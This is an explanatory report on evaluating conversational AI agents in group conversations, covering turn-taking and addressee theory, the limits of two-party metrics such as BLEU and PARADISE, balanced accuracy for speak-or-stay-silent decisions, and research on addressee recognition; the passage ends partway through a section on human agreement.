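# Evaluating conversational agents in groups: turn-taking, addressees and shared context

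## How a conversation among several people differs from one between two

A conversational agent is a computer program that talks with people in ordinary language, in writing or aloud. Most agents talk with one person at a time, but some also join conversations with three or more participants. Researchers call these multi-party conversations, and call those between two participants dyadic. Evaluating an agent in a group means measuring how well it takes part, including how well it judges when to say nothing. Most measures of conversational quality don't capture this because researchers designed them for one user and one assistant.

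An invented example shows the difficulties of group conversation. Ruth, Omar and Kasia are planning a long weekend in Porto in a group chat that includes an agent. Ruth asks Omar what time he lands on Friday. Kasia, who has been looking for somewhere to stay, writes "two flats, one sec", and Omar puts a thumbs-up on her message. Kasia posts two links and asks which one people prefer. Omar writes "ten to seven, if it's on time". Ruth writes "the second, the first has no heating". Kasia remarks that the bot found them a nicer, cheaper place in Ghent last year. Omar asks whether the metro still runs from the airport that late. The agent is halfway through a long reply when Ruth writes "found it, runs till one". Kasia also told the agent privately on Tuesday that she is short of money this month.

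An agent is right to reply to every message from a single user, but doing so in this group chat would be a nuisance. The agent could answer Ruth's question accurately because Omar pasted his booking into the chat on Monday, but Ruth asked Omar. Kasia's remark is about the agent but addressed to her friends. "The second" comes straight after a flight time but has nothing to do with flights.

### Speaker, addressee, side participant, overhearer

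The sociologist Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, argued that "speaker" and "hearer" are too crude to describe what happens when people talk. He called people with an official place in a conversation "ratified participants", whether or not they are listening. Bystanders are within sight or earshot but have no official place, though they may hear every word. They overhear if they catch the talk by chance and eavesdrop if they try to catch it. Among the ratified hearers, Goffman distinguished the addressed recipient, whom the speaker looks at and expects to speak next, from the unaddressed ones. This last distinction disappears in a conversation between two people, because the only ratified hearer is always the one addressed.

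The psychologist Clark (1996), in *Using language*, uses a simpler set of roles. When Alan asks Barbara whether she has seen his dog, with Connie also in the conversation and Damon standing nearby, Alan is the speaker, Barbara the addressee, Connie a side participant and Damon an overhearer. Barbara should answer. Connie need not, but Alan still has to make sure she understands what he is asking and that he is asking Barbara. He has no such duty to Damon, and may even disguise the question from him by asking after "you-know-what".

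These roles apply to one utterance at a time. When Ruth asks Omar about his flight, the agent and Kasia are side participants. When Omar asks about the metro, he names nobody and seems to be speaking to the whole circle, a case Goffman also describes, so the agent is one of three addressees. Kasia's remark about Ghent is also about the agent, which is a side participant again.

What a speaker takes for granted can depend on whether a listener is a side participant or an overhearer, even if both hear the same words. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had one person, the director, talk with two partners in succession to arrange a set of unusual figures. With the first partner, directors began with long, tentative descriptions and worked down to short, definite ones. They kept using the short descriptions with the second partner if that person had been a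 silent side participant in the first conversation. If the second partner had not been a participant, the descriptions became less efficient, even when that person had heard the whole first conversation and seen the figures. The study involved only people, so it does not show whether speakers would assume as much shared context with an agent that had been silently present in the chat.

Goffman also observed that speakers often show whom they are addressing by gaze alone, although they can use a name. In a text chat, participants cannot see each other's gaze, so they have to infer the addressee from names, reply links and the meaning of the message. Omar's question about the metro has no name or reply link.

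### Who speaks next

In 1974 three researchers working from audio recordings of everyday talk, Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, proposed a small set of rules for how people pass the turn. A turn is one participant's continuous contribution before another takes over. Speakers build turns out of units such as a sentence, a phrase or a single word, and every unit reaches a point at which the turn could be complete. At the first such point, three rules apply in order:

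1. If the current speaker has selected someone, for example by putting a question to them by name, that person has the right and the duty to speak next. Nobody else has either.
2. If the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If the current speaker has selected nobody and nobody else starts, the current speaker may continue, but need not.

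If the speaker does continue, the three rules apply again at the next possible ending, and at each one after that until the speaker changes. Since the rules apply in order, a speaker who wants to choose the next speaker has to do so before the first possible ending, because after that someone else may start talking.

In a conversation between two people, the first two rules hardly affect who speaks next. Whether Ruth selects Omar or he simply starts, he is the next speaker because no one else is there. Turns alternate, and what varies is mainly their length. If Ruth selects Omar, the first rule still obliges him to answer right away. If she doesn't, he can let a possible end of her turn pass without losing his chance to speak, because he will be next sooner or later.

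In a conversation between two people, a listener who lets a chance to speak pass can still count on getting the next turn. With three or more, somebody else may take that turn and hand it to a fourth person. Anyone who wants to speak must therefore start at the first opportunity, and a speaker who wants to choose the next one must do so quickly, so turns tend to get shorter. The order of speakers also becomes unpredictable. Schegloff, in *Parties and Talking Together*, points out that three people do not speak in a fixed rotation, A then B then C, and do not seem to follow any other formula. They settle each change of speaker as it comes, and the same procedure produces strict alternation when there are only two people.

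When several people are present, the first rule excludes some of them. Ruth's question gives the turn to Omar and withholds it from Kasia and the agent. Under the second rule, people compete to speak first. Sacks and his co-authors print an exchange in which Jim asks whether any of the others has read a certain story, without singling anyone out, and Ken and Roger both answer. Omar's question about the metro is also open to anyone. Both the agent and Ruth may answer it, but once Ruth has done so, the rest of the agent's reply is unnecessary.

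The rules also determine whether a silence belongs to one person. Sacks and colleagues say that people hear a silence after a question to a named person as that person's pause before answering. If Ruth asks Omar a question and he takes ten minutes to answer, the silence is his pause. After a remark that selects nobody, a silence is a gap that anyone may fill, and if nobody does, the talk lapses. An agent that measures only the length of a silence cannot tell a pause from a gap.

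Turns do not spread evenly across a group either. The person who spoke just before the current speaker tends to speak next. Two people alternate anyway, but in a group of three this tendency can leave one person out, and in a group of four it can leave out two. Goffman thought that friendly conversation ideally gives everyone an equal share of speaking, being spoken to and merely listening, but that this hardly ever happens. A group of four or more can also split into two conversations. Sacks and colleagues transcribe a conversation in which Lori and Ben keep discussing Ben's new hearing aid while Max, Bill and Ethel start discussing whether a salami has dried out.

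In a group, a speaker may have to try several times to be heard. Schegloff describes a conversation in a furniture store in which Mike tries seven times to tell James that whoever broke his window should have let him know. Mike gives up four times because someone else is talking, and twice he finishes while another person is speaking, to no effect. Only the seventh attempt is mostly free of overlap, and James agrees.

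Schegloff points out that the rules of turn-taking distribute turns among parties, and a party can contain more than one person. Three couples deciding what to do with their evening may talk as three parties, with either partner answering for both. In one of his recordings, a couple arrive at dinner with good news about a friend in hospital, and their two hosts respond at the same moment, one saying she already knows and the other asking what the news is. Someone counting every overlap as an interruption would miscount here, because the hosts are joint recipients of the news and share a single turn slot.

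The rules have limits as a guide for agents. They describe speech, but in a text chat nobody sees a message until its author sends it, so two people can answer at once without knowing, and an answer can still be acceptable an hour later. The second rule also lets an agent start whenever nobody has been selected, even if it has nothing worth adding.

### Common ground, threads, backchannels and the floor

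Common ground, in Clark's account, is the knowledge, beliefs and suppositions that people believe they share. It comes from belonging to the same communities, what they have seen and heard together, and their earlier conversations. Two people have one such store, but in a larger group every subset has its own. Omar's arrival time is common ground for the whole chat once he has posted it. Kasia's shortage of money is common ground between Kasia and the agent only, so if the agent recommended the cheaper flat "given Kasia's budget", it would reveal something she had not told the others.

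Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, propose that people add what is said to their common ground by seeking the mutual belief that listeners have understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. In their example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, and she checks that she heard the last words correctly before she answers. Until he confirms them, neither can treat the question as understood. In a group, each listener may be at a different stage of understanding. For example, in a group discussing two flats, Ruth may clearly have looked at both, while Omar has not mentioned them and nobody can tell whether he has opened the links.

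A thread is a chain of messages linked by replies. The Porto chat has two overlapping threads. One runs from Ruth's question about the flight to her "found it", and the other from "two flats, one sec" to the remark about Ghent. In *Multi-Party Conversational Agents*, a survey of research on group agents, Sapkota, Shah and colleagues (2025) call the task of sorting overlapping messages into coherent threads conversation disentanglement. Threads can tangle more easily in a chat than in speech. The salami conversation divided because the people split into groups, which takes at least four people. Ruth, Omar and Kasia can carry on two threads with only three people because written messages stay on the screen until someone answers.

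The floor is the recognised right to speak at a given moment. Kasia claims it with "one sec", announcing that something is coming. If the agent posted its own selection of flats before her links arrived, it would be interrupting her, even though she is silent.

A backchannel is a brief signal of listening, such as "uh-huh", that does not take the floor. It shows that the listener expects the speaker to go on. Clark notes that "uh-huh" is not possible in most written settings, because writer and reader are not active at the same time. In the chat, Omar's thumbs-up is a backchannel. It acknowledges that Kasia is about to post something, and an agent that read it as a vote for a flat would have misunderstood him.

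### Where agents take part in groups

OpenAI's ChatGPT is a clear recent example. In November 2025 the company began a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan that let people invite up to twenty others into a chat, and a week later it announced that it was extending the feature worldwide. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), the model judges from what people are saying whether to reply or keep silent, and anyone can call on it by writing its name. It can also react with an emoji, which gives it a backchannel.

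Several other design choices address the difficulties in the Porto chat. ChatGPT did not use anyone's private memory in a group, which would have kept Kasia's finances out of the chat but also prevented the agent from discreetly taking them into account. If anyone under eighteen was using the chat, it reduced sensitive content for everyone. Each reply counted against the usage limit of the person ChatGPT was responding to, so the system had to choose one person even when a question was put to the whole group. The launch post gives no figures on how often the model correctly judged when to speak.

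OpenAI is winding down the group chats it piloted in ChatGPT, and nobody has been able to create or join one since 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* explains that the company wants a simpler product and will apply elsewhere what it learned. At the launch, Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) had reported that most users so far preferred talking to AI one to one. Neither the closure nor that preference shows whether the agent behaved badly in groups or whether few people wanted it there. The technology writer M.G. Siegler noted that Meta had already put AI into its chat apps, including Messenger, though not as their main function.

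Besides group chats, Sapkota and colleagues list team meetings, online games and customer support forums as settings where conversations have more than two participants. They say a capable group agent could also be used in collaborative tools and sociable robots. *Beyond Dyadic Dialogue* (2026), another survey, adds classrooms and cites work on an agent that leads conversation exercises for groups of elderly people with cognitive impairment. These settings place quite different demands on an agent. For example, an agent that takes the minutes of a meeting can stay silent, but it has to know who agreed to do what.

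Speech makes it harder for an agent to tell whether it is being addressed. A voice device in a kitchen can hear everything said there, but very little of it is addressed to the device, so for most of the day it is a bystander. Goffman describes a human precedent, a taxi driver whose front-seat passenger talks sometimes to him and sometimes to friends in the back, and trusts him to work out which remarks are meant for him without taking his eyes off the road. A robot with a camera can at least see where people are looking, and a robot with a face can show whom it is addressing.

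### What there is to test

Six abilities follow from all this, and an agent may have some of them without the others.

- Addressee: working out whom each message is for, whether one person, everyone, or people who happen to be talking about the agent.
- Whether to speak: choosing between a contribution and silence when the rules of turn-taking allow either.
- When to speak: finding a moment that does not cut across Kasia's "one sec" and does not come after Ruth has already found the answer.
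- Stopping: giving way once someone else takes the floor or the reply is no longer of use, and carrying on through a mere "uh-huh".
- Memory: keeping track of who said what, and in which thread, so that "the second" means a flat.
- Audience: knowing what each person present has heard, and what the agent may say in front of them. Recommending a cheap flat is fine if the agent keeps its reason to itself.

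## What two-party metrics assume and where the assumptions fail

Researchers were already arguing about how to score conversational agents in the early 1990s, when the agents looked up train times and flights for one caller at a time. Today's usual measures still suit such exchanges. They cover how closely a reply matches one a person wrote, whether and how fast the agent replies, whether its answer is correct, and how satisfied the user is.

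### The usual measures

BLEU counts the short runs of words that a reply shares with a reference reply. BERTScore compares the two texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words, so a paraphrase can still score well. *MPCEVAL* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) objects that measures of this kind assume a unique correct response, although a conversation can usually continue in several good ways. This is the single-reference problem. If Ruth's "found it, runs till one" is the reference answer to Omar's question about the metro, the correct reply "yes, the last train is at 1 a.m." shares no words with it, while the wrong reply "found it, runs till two" shares four words out of five. BERTScore would probably give the correct reply more credit than BLEU would, but it still compares that reply with a single text. The problem is worse in a group, because the next message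 could have come from any of several people, and what Ruth would write is often a poor model for what an agent should write. When the agent should have said nothing, there is no text to compare.

Response rate is the share of user turns that the agent answers, and latency is the time from the end of the user's turn to the start of the reply. Answer correctness is the share of answers that match a known answer, or that a human or model judge accepts as equivalent.

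User satisfaction comes from asking people. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to connect it with the other measures. Each test user gets a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Torino to Milano, talks to the agent and then fills in a survey. The evaluator checks which facts the two of them managed to exchange against the facts in the scenario, and expresses the match as kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for full agreement. The evaluator also counts costs, such as the number of utterances or the number spent on repairing misunderstandings. A linear regression then finds the weights with which success and costs best predict the survey ratings:

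performance = α × N(kappa) − (w₁ × N(cost₁) + w₂ × N(cost₂) + …)

Here α and the w's are the fitted weights, and N converts each quantity to standard deviations from its mean so that all are on a common scale. Walker and her co-authors illustrated the method with invented ratings from sixteen users. The weights were 0.40 for task success and 0.78 for repairs, so an agent that failed more often but needed less repair had the higher predicted performance. Once the weights are known, an evaluator can predict satisfaction without more surveys.

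The method worked moderately well on real data. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* reports that the fitted function explained 55% of the variance in satisfaction on data from TOOT, a train-information system. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), fitted functions scored much higher when tested on data from TOOT than on data from another dialogue system, ANNIE, and the framework could not tell different groups of users apart.

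### Every turn calls for a reply

A high response rate is good only if every turn calls for a response. With one user, that is often a reasonable assumption. *CounselPlex* (2026), which presents a spoken counselling model, gives a missing reply a score of 1.0 instead of leaving it out of the average, so models that answer less often score lower. This makes sense in counselling, where a client who describes a bad week and hears nothing has good reason to feel let down. But in a group, when Ruth asks Omar what time he lands, the same convention would penalise the agent for correctly staying silent.

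An agent with a useful answer may still have reason to stay silent in a group. Speaking might interrupt the flow, duplicate another participant's role or make the conversation less coherent (*When2Speak*, 2026). Most speech benchmarks expect a response to every item, so they never count silence as correct (Ma, Feng and colleagues, *Duplex-MPE*, 2026).

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A recorded group conversation contains 40 pauses. The agent should speak at 6 of them and stay silent at the other 34. Agent A speaks at all 40, while Agent B speaks at 5 of the 6 and 3 of the 34.

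| Agent | Speaks when it should | Silent when it should be | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, speaks at every pause | 6 of 6 | 0 of 34 | 15% | 50% |
| B, speaks selectively | 5 of 6 | 31 of 34 | 90% | 87% |
| Never speaks | 0 of 6 | 34 of 34 | 85% | 50% |

On the six requests alone, A has a response rate of 100% and B 83%. An evaluator who reported only that figure would recommend A, even though it speaks at every pause. Accuracy over all 40 pauses puts B far ahead, 90% to 15%, but it also gives 85% to an agent that never speaks. That agent's score rises as requests become rarer, and would reach 95% with 2 requests in 40 pauses.

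Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. It is the mean of two success rates, one for the moments that call for speech and one for the moments that call for silence:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of speech moments at which the agent spoke + share of silence moments at which it stayed silent)

Any agent that does the same thing every time scores 50%, however rare the requests are. B scores the mean of 83.3% and 91.2%, which is 87%.

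Real systems behave like agent A. *MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tests speech agents in synthetic conversations with three simulated people. In one scenario, the clip always ends with someone calling on the agent by name, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime responded 100% of the time. The other scenario is a game whose rules determine whose turn it is, and the agent should speak in half the cases and stay silent in the other half. GPT-Realtime made the right choice 48% of the time, slightly below chance. To check whether the rules were the problem, Shih and her co-authors ran 50 dialogues of the same game with only one human player, and GPT-Realtime's accuracy rose to 76%. It could therefore follow the rules reasonably well with one player, but not with three. The recordings were clean, had no overlapping speech, and each tested a single decision, so live conversation would probably be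 harder.

Text models can also speak when they should stay silent. Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Speak or Stay Silent*, gave language models transcripts from the television series *Friends* and asked whether a particular character should speak next. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose to speak whenever someone had addressed the character directly, but it correctly chose silence in only 6% of cases where others had just mentioned the character. Its balanced accuracy was 51%. Among speech models, PersonaPlex spoke in almost every stretch where Ma and colleagues expected silence.

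Balanced accuracy also has a weakness, because it can favor an agent that interrupts more often. With 6 requests and 34 silences, a missed request lowers the score by about 8 points and an intrusion by only 1.5. An agent C that answers all six requests but interrupts the group eight times would score 88%, a point above B, which interrupts three times. The score doesn't measure whether people would prefer C, so evaluators should publish the success rates for requests and silences next to the mean.

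A score of 100% is also an unrealistic target. Three people who judged 360 of the *Friends* cases reached a balanced accuracy of only 60% to 66%. Their judgments were scored against what the character did in the script, but a character who stayed silent could often have spoken without anyone minding.

### The agent knows who is speaking, and to whom

In a two-party conversation, anything the user says is meant for the agent, so an evaluator can score the reply without asking whether the agent was the right one to give it. In a two-party transcript, Kasia's remark that the bot found them a nicer place in Ghent would look like a mildly critical compliment, and an agent that thanked her and offered to look for something cheaper would score well. But in the Porto chat she is talking to her friends. Answer correctness has the same problem, because an agent that told Ruth when Omar lands would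 get full marks for answering a question put to Omar.

Two-party measures also treat the speaker's name as redundant, because speakers alternate. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) represents each message by its author, time and content, and notes that with one user and one agent the author "trivially alternates" and so carries no information. In a group, the author can change what a message means. If Ruth writes "the second, the first has no heating", she is voting, but if Kasia writes it, she is warning the others about a flat she found herself.

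Shih and colleagues measured how removing speaker labels affects comprehension of a discussion. Working from transcripts, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 87% of questions correctly when each line carried an anonymous speaker label, and 5% without labels. The gap is so wide partly because the researchers kept only questions that a text model had failed to answer from the unlabelled words. The result shows that a group conversation can hold information that only the speaker labels reveal, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations do.

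Metrics that refer only to "the user" also assume that each question has one answer. If Ruth and Omar have different flights and each asks "what time do I need to be at the airport?", a correct agent gives them different times. Most benchmarks store a single answer per question and don't record who asked, which is fine as long as the same person always asks.

### One listener and one verdict

Two-party metrics assume that a reply needs to suit only the user it answers, but in a group everyone reads it. A measure that scored "the second flat fits your budget better" against Kasia's question alone would not penalize the reply for giving away her secret. Less seriously, a careful six-paragraph answer to Ruth may satisfy her completely while pushing Omar's unanswered question off everyone's screen.

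PARADISE and most later surveys use one person's satisfaction to judge a conversation, which makes sense when only one person took part. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 6, Omar gives the agent a 6 because it found his metro, Ruth gives it a 5, and Kasia gives it a 1 because it talked over her links. The mean is 4, the same as for an agent that all three found acceptable and rated 4, but it's hard to believe that the two agents did equally well. If the evaluator surveyed only the person who asked the question, the data would not include Kasia's rating.

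The other parts of the formula have similar problems. Kappa requires a scenario with a defined goal, but Kasia wants a cheap flat and Ruth wants a warm one. The number of utterances counts against the agent, yet three friends joking about salami would lengthen the conversation through no fault of the agent. An evaluator could fix some of this by fitting separate weights for people who addressed the agent and people who were only affected by it. That would require far more surveys, and it might not work, because the framework has had difficulty distinguishing user groups.

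Evaluations of group agents can rest on the same assumption. In *Multi-Party Chat*, Wei, Shuster and colleagues (2023) tested their models in role-play conversations among three characters, with a human playing one and models playing the other two. Each conversation therefore had only one human rater, so this design could not reveal disagreement between two humans in the same conversation about the same agent.

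### What a test of conversational form can and cannot see

Some two-party benchmarks avoid several of these problems. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model makes the right kind of move in a conversation. The model reads a short transcript between a user and an agent and writes the agent's next turn. A second model classifies that turn as an answer, a repetition, an acknowledgement, a silence and so on, and fixed rules determine which kinds are acceptable at that point. The benchmark has 720 examples built on 14 patterns, which come from the same research tradition as the turn-taking rules of Sacks and his colleagues. Any wording that performs the right action passes, so the single-reference problem largely disappears.

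After a closing remark such as "got it", or a cancellation such as "never mind", the model can pass by acknowledging it or by saying nothing. Models passed 75% of the tests with closing remarks, and in 81% of the failures the judge found that they had gone on answering. They did worst when the user asked them to repeat something, passing only 21% of the time, mostly because they rephrased it instead. On the set of everyday conversations, overall scores ran from 75% for a small Llama model to 91% for two Qwen models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 85%. Apart from Claude Haiku, the six models tested had eight billion parameters or fewer, so these figures describe small models, not the strongest ones of late 2026. The scoring looks sound, but only one person checked it, labelling 60 responses and agreeing with the judge on pass or fail in 95% of them (kappa 0.90).

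Moore and colleagues designed NC-Bench to test natural conversation in general, but all its transcripts have exactly two participants, and its rules would give wrong results with more. When a user writes "got it", the rules count silence and a reply such as "Glad to help clarify!" as equally good, which is reasonable between two people. If Ruth writes "got it" to Kasia in a group chat, though, that reply from the agent would be out of place. "What did you say?" is addressed to whoever spoke last, who may not be the agent. "Never mind" cancels only the speaker's own request, so if Ruth and Omar have both asked about the metro and Ruth writes "never mind", the agent still owes Omar an answer.

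### Prefixing names

For text agents, some of these problems can be fixed by putting each speaker's name in front of each message, giving the model the result as one long user message, and evaluating as before. In the game that Shih and colleagues devised, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly between speech and silence 98% of the time when its transcript had speaker labels and 49% of the time when it did not. Much of the difficulty in that game was knowing who had spoken.

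But a writer's name on a message doesn't show whom they were addressing. The game's rules determine the next player once the current one is known, but no such rule determines who speaks next when friends plan a weekend. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro transcripts with speaker labels and requests meant for an assistant called Aria. The model responded to 94.7% of the requests that named Aria and 30.4% of those that did not, where it had to infer the addressee from context. The two versions of each scenario also differed slightly in other wording, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is far too large to attribute to those small differences alone.

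Speech agents do not get speaker names. They have to work out from sound alone that a new person has started talking, and none of the real-time speech agents did better than about 53% in the game.

Prefixing each message with the speaker's name changes what the model reads but not how its output is scored. If the evaluator still expects a reply after every message, an agent that follows the group chat perfectly will lose marks for staying silent when Ruth asks Omar a question. The evaluator may also still accept only one correct answer per question and survey only one participant.

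### How certain two-party talk is

Two-party conversation is also complicated. People pause mid-turn, interrupt one another and accept many different replies. According to *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025), pauses within a turn are typically longer than the gaps between turns, so silence is an unreliable sign that a user has finished, even when there is only one user. *AVCC* (2026) reports that people predicting the next speaker from audio and video were right 63.1% of the time with two speakers and 57.0% with three. Guessing would succeed about half the time with two speakers and a third of the time with three, so people were further above chance in the larger group.

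Researchers already use balanced accuracy for two-party speech when they predict whether a speaker will continue or hand over, as in *Multilingual Turn-taking Prediction Using Voice Activity Projection* (2024). They use it because always predicting the more common outcome then scores only 0.5. Walker and colleagues complained in 1997 that a fixed key of reference answers ties the evaluation to one way of conducting the dialogue.

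Two-party evaluation has these weaknesses too, and some of the remedies come from it, but mistakes have different consequences in a group. An agent that waits too long may lose its turn to somebody else. An agent that speaks when it shouldn't wastes a single user's time, but in a group it may also take another participant's turn. Ignoring silence somewhat inflates an agent's score in a two-party evaluation, while in a group it can change which agent ranks higher.

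### What carries over

Factual correctness can be scored the same way in groups. The last metro leaves at the same time whoever asks and however many people are listening. Ma and colleagues score correctness separately from the decision to speak, and their results show that the two can differ widely. FLM-Audio, an open speech model, was speaking after 1,901 of 2,000 requests that named the assistant, and it gave the right answer to 2 of them.

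A separate correctness score needs a stated denominator, because a silent agent gives no answer to mark. *CounselPlex* shows how the choice of denominator can make a model look better than it is. On the turns that all four tested models had answered, PersonaPlex came close to the counselling model built on it. But that subset left out many of the difficult turns, because the less responsive models had stayed silent on them. An agent in a group could likewise raise its correctness score by answering only easy questions. Shih and colleagues guard against this by also reporting a stricter score that counts a case only if the agent was right both about whether to speak and in what it said. Under this stricter measure, GPT-Realtime's score on the game fell from 48% to 28%.

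Latency still applies as a metric in groups when someone calls on the agent by name, because that person is waiting for it, as a single user would be. GPT-Realtime took an average of six seconds to start speaking after such a request. A single user would have to wait, but in a group, six seconds is enough time for somebody else to answer.

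## Judging whom an utterance is addressed to

Addressee recognition is the task of working out which participant or participants a speaker is talking to. Most tests build on Goffman's concept of the addressed recipient, the hearer the speaker most expects to answer.

Jovanovic, op den Akker and Nijholt adopted this definition in 2006 in *Addressee Identification in Face-to-Face Meetings*, one of the earlier attempts to automate the task. Its wording, "more than from the others", makes address a matter of degree, but nearly every test since has treated it as a choice from a list.

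### Mentioned, replied to, next to speak

When Kasia says the bot found them a nicer place in Ghent, she is talking to her friends about the agent. Jin, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn*, sorted lines from television scripts by how each one refers to people. Every model they tested did worst on lines like Kasia's, which mention someone other than the addressee. A small model had shown the same weakness in the *Friends* test.

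The person a speaker replies to is usually an addressee but may not be the only one. Jovanovic and her co-authors give the example of A asking B a question and B addressing the answer to the whole group. When Ruth writes "the second, the first has no heating", she is replying to Kasia, but the message is also for Omar, who is choosing a flat too. A test that used the chat's reply link to identify the addressee would leave him out.

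The addressee does not always speak next. In an invented example, Alice is telling Ben that his proposal costs too much when she looks at Clara, says "correct me if I'm wrong", and continues without giving Clara the turn. In *A comparison of addressee detection methods for multiparty conversations*, op den Akker and Traum counted how often the addressee spoke next in the AMI corpus, recordings of four people designing a television remote control. They counted dialogue acts, stretches of speech that do one thing, such as asking or agreeing. Speakers addressed 2,743 acts to one person, and that person spoke next after 63% of them. The figure was 78% for acts that asked for something, such as information or an opinion. In the scripts that Jin and her co-authors used, the next speaker was among the addressees 78% of the time in Chinese and 81% in English, so treating the next speaker as an addressee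 would be wrong there in about one case in five.

### What the labels allow

Human annotators supply most of the reference answers, choosing from a fixed list of labels. For a voice device among several people, the labels are often just speech to the device and speech to another person. Jovanovic and her co-authors let annotators choose one person, a subgroup, all the listeners or "unknown", and left out talk to oneself. Subgroups were so rare that the researchers dropped that label before testing. The AMI annotators had no label for subgroups, and they used "unknown" so unreliably that op den Akker and Traum merged it with "group". A "group" label in the merged data can mean that the speaker was talking to everyone or that the annotator couldn't tell.

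Mori, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue*, took a longer list of labels from *Annotation of Addressing Behavior in Multi-Party Conversation*. For a conversation among three people, it has a label for each person, plus "everyone", "whoever", "none", "other" (somebody outside the conversation) and "unknown". The difference between "everyone" and "whoever" matters to an agent. Kasia's question about which flat people prefer is for everyone, so she wants an answer from each person. Omar's question about the metro is for whoever knows, so one answer is enough. But annotators hardly ever agreed on the label "whoever". When one of them chose it, another was about 17 times as likely to choose "everyone" as to choose "whoever" too, and Mori and her co-authors eventually merged the two labels.

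### From meeting rooms to chat logs

Jovanovic and her co-authors trained statistical classifiers on 12 short meetings of four people, about 75 minutes in all, using what the speaker said, where people were looking, and who had just said what to whom. Always answering "the whole group" would have been right 40% of the time. Their better classifier was right 53% of the time using the wording, 66% using gaze, 73% using the preceding conversation, and about 83% using all three. In around two thirds of its errors, it confused one person with the group.

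Scores of this kind depend heavily on how much of the talk is addressed to the group. An earlier rule-based method by Traum worked well in a military training simulation, where people often called each other by name. On the AMI meetings it scored 36%, far below the 54% from always answering "group", because it almost never chose "group". Op den Akker and Traum wrote new rules based on names, the word "you", the previous addressee and whom the speaker looked at for more than 80% of the dialogue act, and these rules reached 65%.

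In 2016 the task moved to text, where there is no gaze to go by. Ouchi and Tsuboi (2016), in *Addressee and Response Selection for Multi-Party Conversation*, asked a system to choose both whom to address and what to say, using data from a chat room where people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Addressee and Response Selection in Multi-Party Conversations with Speaker Interaction RNNs*, improved on their model with SI-RNN, which keeps a running numerical summary of each participant and updates it differently depending on whether that person sent the message, received it or only saw it. Given the previous 15 messages and two candidate replies, SI-RNN picked the right addressee 80.5% of the time. The 2016 model did so 68.5% of the time, barely better than the 67.7% for a rule that picked the last person to have addressed the responder by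 name.

The chat-room data has a limitation that later work shares. The reference addressee is the name a writer typed at the start of a message, and only about a third of messages have one. The rest are used only as context, so the test leaves out messages like Omar's about the metro, which name no one and are where an agent most needs to judge the addressee.

### What language models get right

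Penzo, Sajedinia and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs suffer from Multi-Party Hangover?*, gave Llama2-13b-chat, an old open model, 15-message conversations among three to six people from the same chat room. They told the model who would write next and asked it to choose whom that person would write to, without showing it the message itself. The options were everyone who had spoken so far and one invented user who had not. The researchers varied the model's input, which could be the full text, a bare list of who had written to whom, a summary, a description of the next writer, or a combination of these.

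The bare list of names, alone or with the full text, did best at every group size, and the full text alone did worst. It would be hard to call this understanding, because with only names to go on, the model was relying on people to keep writing to those they had been writing to. This worked when the next writer had dealt with one or two people, but accuracy fell as that number rose, and beyond two the bare list had no advantage over other inputs. An agent in the Porto chat would not have such a list, because it would have to work out the addressee of every earlier message.

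Prompt wording also affected accuracy at identifying addressees. Penzo and colleagues wrote three versions of each prompt, and average accuracy was up to 10.9% below that of the best version. When the same model had to choose between two replies, the gap never exceeded 2.1%. They tested one model on one chat room, so these effects may differ in size elsewhere, but small differences between addressee scores could easily come from the prompt.

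Jin and her co-authors set a task closer to what an agent faces. The model gets a list of the characters and the dialogue up to and including the line in question, and names everyone the line is addressed to. One score, exact match, counts an answer only if it has all the right names and no others. The other, the F-score, gives partial credit by combining the share of named people who are correct with the share of addressees who are named. If a message is for Omar, Kasia and the agent, and the model names only Omar and Kasia, exact match is 0 and the F-score is 0.8.

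The lines came from Chinese television dramas (8,978 lines) and English-language series (2,587). GPT-5 mini identified the addressee exactly in 73% of the Chinese lines, and in 79% when the prompt also stated how the characters were related, such as parent and child or boss and subordinate. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61% to 64% and Qwen3-32B only from 73% to 74%. On the English lines, GPT-5 mini did not improve significantly, while Llama rose from 64% to 72%. Stating the relationships raised the exact-match scores of three of the four models by 7 to 8 points on Chinese lines that used a role, as in "Mom, can you help me with this?" The same three gained 4 to 7 points on lines that mention someone other than the addressee.

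Training on the task helped far more than any prompt. After training, Llama reached 81% on the Chinese lines without information about the characters' relationships and 87% with it. Some of this gain may come from knowledge of particular characters, since the same ones appear in the training and test dialogues. Replacing the characters' names with codes such as P1 cut untrained Qwen's score from 73% to 59%, possibly because some names, such as "Liu's mom", reveal a relationship.

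Judging addressees seems harder in unscripted speech. In 2025 Inoue and others from the Kyoto group tested GPT-4o on recordings of three people chatting in Japanese, and it did barely better than chance. Only about 20% of turns had an explicit addressee, so always answering "nobody in particular" would be right about 80% of the time. Newer models do much better on clear cases. Mori and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which a multimodal model achieved a macro-F1 (the F-score averaged equally over the labels) above 0.9, but it covers only turns after which a single next speaker was identifiable.

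### How far people agree

One of the Chinese lines shows a problem with all these scores. A teacher says "Students, I am sorry for being late today" and asks the class to turn to page 45. The reference answer names a pupil and the principal. A model that was told the characters' ranks named only the pupil, which counts as a failure on exact match. But the principal is not a student, and many people would have given the model's answer.

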